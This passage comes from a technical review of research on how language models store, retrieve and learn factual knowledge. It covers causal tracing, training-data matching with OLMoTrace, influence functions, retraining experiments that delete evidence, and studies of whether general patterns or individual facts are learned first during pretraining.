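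Saynova and colleagues also trained a small neural network to identify the scenario from the tracing results alone. Its accuracy was 72–78%, compared with 25% for guessing. For GPT-2 XL, it classified 180 of 250 recall examples correctly and 52 as heuristics. These figures may be too high. The GPT-2 XL recall examples cover only 191 facts in different wordings, so the same facts probably appeared in both training and testing.

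### How clean are the four groups?

Of the 1,209 prompts used for the earlier tracing results, 510 contained a possible shortcut and 365 had obscure subjects, with 172 in both groups. Only about 478 prompts, or 40%, passed both checks.

Some independent evidence supports the filters. For 22 of the 1,209 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the right answer more probable, and the filters had flagged the wording of 18 of these. Some prompts gave the answer away in their last words, such as one that ended "professionally plays the sport of ice". A few contained the word "not", which made the supposedly correct answer false.

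But the filters miss some guesses. Of GPT-2 XL's confident answers about invented subjects, the filters found no clue in 1,771 and exactly one kind of clue in 8,352. The model associated the invented Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, presumably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Similar guesses about real people could have ended up in the recall group if they happened to be correct.

Like the LAMA filters, the PRISM filters can discard facts the model had stored. The recall group therefore over-represents facts that cannot be guessed from a name, and these may be stored differently from the rest.

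Page views are a rough stand-in for memorisation because they measure readers' interest in a subject, not whether the model has learned a particular fact about it. Thomas Ong qualified with a score of 1,418, just above the cut-off of 1,000. *LMEnt* (2025) uses a more direct measure, counting how often the subject and answer appear together in a model's training text. It reports that models recall frequent facts better, but that frequency alone does not explain which facts they learn and forget.

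A more serious problem is that every heuristics example has an invented subject, while every recall example has a well-known one. The peak at the subject's last token could therefore reflect a familiar name instead of retrieval of the specific fact. For a familiar person, the early layers may add many attributes to the hidden state whether or not the model uses them. One could test this by tracing confident wrong answers about famous people with misleading names. The peak would suggest familiarity if it remained, but the case for recall would be much stronger if it disappeared.

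The results also depend on how probable the answers are. The main comparison used each scenario's most probable answers, but among the least probable ones, the end of the prompt mattered more, even for recall and heuristics. Requiring consistent answers controls only loosely for the model's confidence, so confidence may explain part of the difference between scenarios.

### Finding the sentence in the training text

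Another way to investigate an answer is to look for its source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches the complete training data of the OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens, for passages that match a model's output word for word.

The search is fast because the tool's index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. The tool finds the longest match for a piece of output by looking up where that piece would fall in the list and checking the entries on either side, since no other entry can share a longer beginning with it. It does this from every position in the output, keeps the matches made up of the rarest combinations of words, and shows up to ten documents for each. Searching an answer of around 450 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

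In one example, OLMo generates the claim that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool finds documents containing the same words. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents as having caused the output, so the match does not show that the model recited one of them.

The main reason is that a match is likely under every account. There are only a few natural ways to say when and why the Space Needle was built, and trillions of tokens of training data probably include most of them. A model that had stored only the association would produce one of those sentences when it put the fact into ordinary English. The same applies to calculations. In solving a competition problem, OLMo calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the tool found an exact match for that step too. The model could have copied the line or worked it out.

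A match between a model's answer and a training document could still help show whether the model recited the document, given the right comparison. If it did, it should be able to produce the document's next sentence, and the answer should become less likely when a prompt rules out the memorised wording. Researchers could also check how often true sentences by people who had never read the document match the training data as closely as the model's answer does.

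The absence of a match is inconclusive too, because a model may recite a passage with one word changed.

### Estimating which documents mattered

*Influence functions* estimate how a model's output would change if a document had been missing from its training. In a common form, the influence of document *d* on answer *a* is

influence(d, a) = ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L is the prediction error, and ∇L is a vector showing how that error changes with each weight. The matrix H describes the curvature of the average error. The score is high if training on the document would shift the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more probable. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so every practical method approximates it.

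In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They scored 5 million training documents for their influence on 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones per model. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though many of the intermediate answers appeared elsewhere in the sample.

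A document that helped with one problem about the slope of a line usually helped with others, often because it demonstrated the method, but documents that helped with one factual question mostly didn't help with others. We would expect this if facts depend on particular pieces of text and calculation depends on a general procedure.

This does not mean that the models recited the documents, because some of the influential documents gave the answer in Spanish or Portuguese, and an English answer could not have been copied word for word from those. The analysis also covered only a sample of the training data and only the MLP weights, so it could have missed important documents and anything stored in attention.

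Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million passages used to train a model with 8 billion weights. For each of 5,415 facts, they compared an influence method called TrackStar with BM25, a standard search method that matches words. BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact. But when they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, the probability of the answer rose by an average of 2.11 percentage points with TrackStar's passages and 0.83 with BM25's.

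Many of the influential passages did not state the fact. The model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The answer looks like a guess based on an Ethiopian name. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam.

The extra training step is an imperfect test of where an answer came from. If a model has already learned a fact from hundreds of statements, training it on one more will hardly change its answer, even if those statements were its only source. Chang and colleagues still found that as models grew and trained for longer, influential passages stated the fact more often, so better models may rely more on direct evidence.

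Word search does well in such comparisons partly because of how researchers set up the task. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that influence methods did better than word search once consistently corrupted labels had broken the overlap between question and document. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant and distracting documents make tracing less accurate. Redundancy is a problem for the whole approach, because if 500 documents give Lindgren's country of birth, removing any one of them barely affects the model's answer, even though removing all 500 might change it completely.

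### Training without the evidence

Researchers can avoid this problem by removing all the relevant text and retraining. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this for short stretches of two OLMo 2 models' training. They identified facts that a model had first learned by a certain checkpoint, replaced related documents in the stretch just before that checkpoint, and repeated the stretch five times.

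Replacing every document that mentioned both a fact's subject and its object made the model learn fewer of the facts, but it still scored 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the relation's most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned *either* entity stopped the model from learning the facts at all. Neither change had much effect on other facts.

The model may have learned some of the surviving facts from earlier documents, which the researchers left unchanged. The complete suppression is also hard to interpret because it required replacing 17–44% of all documents in the stretch. Removing the word "Sweden" takes away the evidence about Lindgren, but it also gives the model less basis for guessing "Sweden" for anyone.

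In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2-style model on English Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose subject and object appeared together in at least ten sentences. For each fact the model had learned, they deleted every sentence containing both entities, and sentences containing just one of them if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions. They then trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

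That small drop is the net result of larger gains and losses. The original model had learned about 660 of the facts, and the new one failed on 261 of them. Since its total was only about 100 lower, it must have gained nearly 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute gains to reduced competition between answers. With "Warsaw" gone, for example, the model can correctly give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. But some facts would have been gained or lost even without the deletions, because the two models received their training text in different orders and a fact counted as learned only if the model got it right in all three wordings. Depending on how much of the change was chance, the deletions caused the loss of between 16% and 40% of the facts the original model had learned. Training a second model on the full text would narrow the range.

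At least 60% of the learned facts survived. If the deletions worked as intended, the new model's training data didn't contain the names of the more obscure subjects, so its correct answers about them were guesses, like answers about invented people. But Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that the search for names may have missed some mentions, such as a surname on its own. For well-known entities, a sentence such as "Its capital is Paris" could have stayed in the training data because it doesn't name France.

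Other work also finds correct answers without direct evidence. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) found that models recalled some facts even when its counts showed no sentence containing both entities, and attributed this to default answers and to learning from related facts. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports that a model further trained on Persian text could still give many facts in Persian after the researchers removed the Persian sentences linking subject and object. That model had already learned facts in English, so it may have carried them over. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text made almost no difference.

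Sindlinger and colleagues also used influence functions to examine facts that the original Wikipedia model had learned and the new one had not. Among the ten most influential sentences for each fact, 19% contained both entities and 66% contained only one. A smaller share contained the wording of the relation with a different entity, such as "capital of" with Germany, or with no entity. This fits the idea that an association, a default answer and a template can all contribute to one prediction. The exact proportions are less reliable, because the scoring method favours very short sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

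Deleting training text about an entity changes both what a model can learn about that entity and how familiar the model is with it. Replacing the answer in every relevant document, for example changing "Sweden" to "Norway", would test for a stored fact without changing how often the model encounters the entity's name.

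## What is learned first: general patterns or particular facts

A trained model can contain default answers, associations and memorised sentences. Tracking a model through training can show whether it learned them in a particular order. If general patterns come first, a model will learn that "was born in" is followed by a place, and which places are common, before it learns where any particular person was born.

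### From typical answers to individual people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this with invented biographies adapted from those of Allen-Zhu and Li. Each of 64,000 people had six randomly chosen attributes, such as a university and an employer. Every biography stated these facts in a random order, using one of 25 templates for each. For each person, the researchers reserved five of the templates for testing, so a model could not pass by reciting sentences about that person. They trained a transformer with 44 million weights for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies, or about 32 biographies per person.

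They compared the model's prediction error with a *no-knowledge baseline*, the lowest error possible for a model that has learned nothing about individuals. There are 200 universities, for example, so the best such a model can do is give each a probability of 1/200. The model went through three phases:

1. Very early in training, the error fell to the baseline. The model had learned which answers were possible for each kind of fact, but gave much the same probabilities for everyone.
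2. The error then stayed at the baseline. This plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people in the training data.
3. Finally, the error dropped below the baseline as the model learned facts about individuals.

The same order appeared with other learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and in a design without attention. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer also goes through a stage where it predicts from the relation alone, provided there are many more subjects than relations.

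This order is unsurprising with data like this, because every biography provides evidence about universities in general, but only one in 64,000 provides evidence about a given person's university. Ordinary text is less uniform, so some individual facts occur more often than many general patterns.

### What forms during the plateau

The model's attention changed during the plateau even though its error did not. In the first phase, the model attended mainly to the words that show what kind of answer to expect. Its attention to the person's name then rose throughout the plateau. This attention connects the name to the position where the model makes its prediction. Without that connection, training on prediction errors barely changes how the model processes the name.

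To test whether these changes matter, Zucchet and colleagues trained one model and saved copies along the way. They then restarted training from the same initial weights, but with the attention patterns of a saved copy. Patterns from later in the plateau made learning faster, and patterns from after it eliminated the plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model, presumably because they directed attention away from the name.

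So the attention needed for recall forms before the MLP layers store many individual facts. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, report something similar for random binary sequences. Training produced attention heads that pass information about a sequence to the MLP layers, and even a one-layer transformer could then memorise a new 100-bit sequence after a few exposures. Random sequences have no typical answers to learn, so the model first learned a reusable method of storage. The general patterns learned first can therefore be default answers or the mechanism for recall, and the biography model developed both before it learned about individuals.

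### Some people more often than others

Zucchet and colleagues also varied how often each person appeared, making the frequency of the i-th person proportional to 1/i^α. With α = 0, everyone is equally common. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. At α = 0.7, the most common of 64,000 people would appear in about 23,000 of the two million biographies and the rarest in about 10.

A few familiar people seem to be enough for the model to develop attention patterns that also work for everyone else. This may partly explain why, in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, adding people with varied biographies helped models answer questions about other people.

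After the plateau, uneven exposure becomes a disadvantage because the model learns slowly about the rarest people. Training on a small group first and then on everyone worked better, reaching 94.9% accuracy with 128,000 people. A model trained only on 83,000 people learned them almost perfectly, but this would amount to 63% of the full group.

### Strangers and new arrivals

When the model began to learn about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in its training data. Its error on these strangers rose above the no-knowledge baseline, so it would have done better to give the same probabilities for everyone, as it had during the plateau. It was still less confident about strangers than about people it had learned. Zucchet and colleagues call these errors hallucinations. (Nichani and colleagues use the same word for the earlier stage, in which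 a model predicts from the relation alone.)

When the finished model was trained on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, while it had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The model's attention patterns hardly changed, and a small MLP with no attention showed the same collapse when it learned new key-value pairs. This suggests that associations in the MLP layers interfere with each other.

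Further training on people the model had already seen did not cause such a collapse. In one experiment, accuracy on 120,000 less common people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%. The sudden introduction of many unfamiliar names, rather than further training itself, may cause the collapse.

### Gaining and losing a fact during pretraining

These models learned only biographies. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), by contrast, inserted invented facts into the ordinary training of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages, including one about a government of Mars led by a statesman called Zorgon. The models received some passages ten times in identical form, 100 training steps apart, some in ten different wordings, and some only once. The researchers then tracked the probability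 the models gave to the right words in sentences from each passage, in paraphrases of those sentences, and in new sentences that combined several facts.

Each exposure raised the probability, which then fell until the next one. The gains accumulated if the exposures came often enough. The 7-billion-weight model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones. The earliest checkpoint had already trained on about 170 billion tokens, so the attention patterns needed for recall may have been in place by then.

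The share of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The table shows the percentage of the gain lost for every tenfold increase in steps, for the 7-billion-weight model after 500 billion tokens of training. The batch is the number of text sequences in each training step.

| Test sentence | Identical passages, batch of 2,048 | Paraphrased passages, batch of 2,048 | Identical passages, batch of 128 | Paraphrased passages, batch of 128 |
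|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the passage | 25 | 21 | 31 | 31 |
| Paraphrase | 25 | 23 | 29 | 32 |
| Combination of facts | 20 | 15 | 26 | 26 |

Identical passages produced larger gains than paraphrased ones at first, but the model lost those gains faster, and by step 2,000 the two had similar results. Chang and colleagues suggest that slower forgetting helps explain why removing duplicates from training data improves models. The evidence for slower forgetting is mixed. With the smaller batch, paraphrasing made no consistent difference, and in the 1-billion-weight model at the same stage, the gain on paraphrased test sentences faded faster after paraphrased passages than after identical ones.

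Extending the line to zero gives an estimate of when the whole gain would be gone. For identical passages and sentences taken from them, the estimate is about 105 billion tokens with the large batch and 2.8 billion with the small one. Much of the difference arises because a small-batch step covers a sixteenth as much text. In steps, the estimates are about 25,000 and 11,000.

Chang and colleagues propose that a model can never learn a fact if the intervals between exposures are longer than a certain threshold. This would explain why models often lack rare facts, but their estimate of the threshold extrapolates a trend from about 1,500 training steps to 25,000. They also measured probabilities and didn't check whether the model would give the answer.

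Models learn real facts less predictably than a fixed threshold implies. *LMEnt* tested a model with 1 billion weights every 20,000 steps as it trained on Wikipedia. Between tests, the model learned 8% of the facts that had appeared in only one to ten passages, and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared in more than a thousand. It learned the most facts in the last interval, though the timing differed between relations. Some of these changes may be noise, because a small change in probability can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Among the very frequent facts, those the model answered correctly had appeared more often with both entities named in full, so explicit names may also matter.

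### Changing roles inside OLMo-7B

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, looked for a similar order inside a model. They examined 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, from 20 to 838 billion tokens of training, and the final model, which had trained on 2.7 trillion. They used 160 facts covering ten relations, such as a country's capital or a film's director. For each token the model predicted, they traced which components made a substantial contribution and sorted these into four roles:

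- *General* components contribute throughout the sentences.
- *Entity* components contribute mainly to the tokens of subjects and answers.
- *Relation-answer* components contribute to the answers for a particular relation.
- *Fact-answer* components contribute to the answer for a particular fact.

A component qualified for a role if it contributed to more than 10% of the relevant tokens, and the researchers gave it the broadest role for which it qualified. The table shows how many of the model's 1,024 attention heads had each role. The entity figures are the total minus the counts for the other roles.

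| Role | First checkpoint | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | 11 | 99 |
| No role | 911 | 601 |

General heads fell from 83% to 55% of all heads with a role, which is consistent with learning general patterns before particular facts. But specialised heads often moved into broader roles, and their number grew because heads that had no role became specialised.

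Fact-answer heads changed the most. Only about a fifth of the heads that had this role in either the last intermediate checkpoint or the final model had it in both, though nearly 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate the two. Heads can also gain or lose the role easily because, with 12 to 20 facts per relation, it usually depends on a single fact. A head with this role helps produce one of the tested answers, but it does not necessarily store that fact, and it may help produce other answers too.

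MLP layers were steadier. Most had a general role early on, and many moved to a relation-answer role after about 150 billion tokens, when accuracy passed 80%. Hakimi and colleagues caution that this stability may come from their method, which used a stricter cut-off for MLP layers and treated each layer as one unit. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so it could keep the same role while the facts it stores changed completely.

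The model's answers also developed from broad to specific. Accuracy first reached 80% after about 100 billion tokens for questions about places and similar categories, and after about 300 billion for names of people. The right person was often among the model's top ten answers before the model could reliably rank that person first.

Another study of pretraining, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), links an early phase to learning short, frequent word sequences. Accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions rose mainly in a later phase, when models learned to use longer contexts.

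### Why small models lose rare material

If a model forgets a fact between exposures, other training text must be changing the weights that carried it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues studied this process in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) by adding two artificial tasks to the training of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. One task was to compare pairs of tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The larger models learned the tasks even when examples were too rare in the training data for the smaller models to learn from.

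The timing of the examples mattered as well as their number. The researchers gave models either one example of the comparison task in every batch or, for instance, 100 examples in every hundredth batch. The total was the same, but models learned less when the gaps were long. In a model with 20 million weights, updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction the weights had to move to learn the task. In a model with 1 billion weights, there was almost no overlap on average.

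Huang and colleagues describe learning in small models as a loop of updating and forgetting. A rare example shifts the weights, and common material shifts them back before the next rare example arrives. A larger model has the capacity to learn the common material well. That material then causes only weak updates, so the model keeps more of what it learned from rare examples.

The experiment did not test rare facts, so applying this to them is an inference. Examples of the comparison task share a hidden order, so learning one pair can help with others, whereas learning where Lindgren was born gives little information about where anyone else was born. Rare facts could be even more vulnerable for this reason.

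*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained models on biographies of 320,000 invented people mixed with web text. When biographies made up 20% of the training text, a model with 70 million weights recalled almost none of the facts, even after about 3,000 exposures to each biography. The model's accuracy began to rise once that share passed about 30%. With the mixture held constant, accuracy jumped from near zero to over 60% once models passed a certain size.

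Lack of space is unlikely to be the whole reason. If the five details about each person take roughly 50 bits, the full set takes 16 million bits. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, this model could hold 140 million bits. Gu and colleagues argue that a small model reduces its total error more by using that capacity for web text. This explanation is compatible with overwriting, which is one way that common material could take over the weights. But overall frequency alone would not explain why longer gaps make learning worse.

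The result also shows that no single interval between repetitions separates learnable facts from unlearnable ones. The 70-million-weight model failed to learn the biographies even though each appeared about once every 170 million training tokens, roughly 600 times the estimated threshold frequency for OLMo-7B.

### What the order explains

If models learn general patterns before particular facts, that would explain why a model that lacks a fact usually still gives the right kind of answer. When a model hasn't learned enough about a person to favour a particular birthplace, the defaults it learned first can determine its answer.

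But when given unfamiliar names, the biography model gave confident wrong answers rather than simply returning to those defaults. One possible reason is that an unfamiliar name partly matches the keys for people the model has learned. Names and facts were unrelated in the experiment, so any resemblance between names was misleading, whereas many name clues in ordinary text are useful.

Later training also affects what a model falls back on. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that as questions became less familiar, models trained further on example answers moved towards the answers typical of the unfamiliar examples in that training. When models were trained with a reward that favoured abstaining on such questions, they abstained. A typical wrong answer may therefore come from this later training rather than from early pretraining.

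The usual order of learning does not show how a model reached a particular answer. A model may answer "London" as a default for one person and from a stored fact for another. Models also learn different facts at different times, and may learn the capital of France before the typical answers for a rare relation. Failure to give a correct answer at an early checkpoint is weak evidence that the model had learned nothing about the fact, because models can recognise a fact before they can produce it. Davidson and colleagues found that the training loss did not indicate when this gap between recognition and production opened or closed.

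Researchers could study how a model learns a single answer by comparing the probability it gives "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren and for invented people called Lindgren at successive training checkpoints. If the probability rose for all of them together, the model would probably be learning about the surname. A later rise for Astrid alone would suggest that it had learned something about her. Her surname could still contribute most of the score for "Sweden" in the finished model, because learning the fact does not remove the earlier association with the surname.
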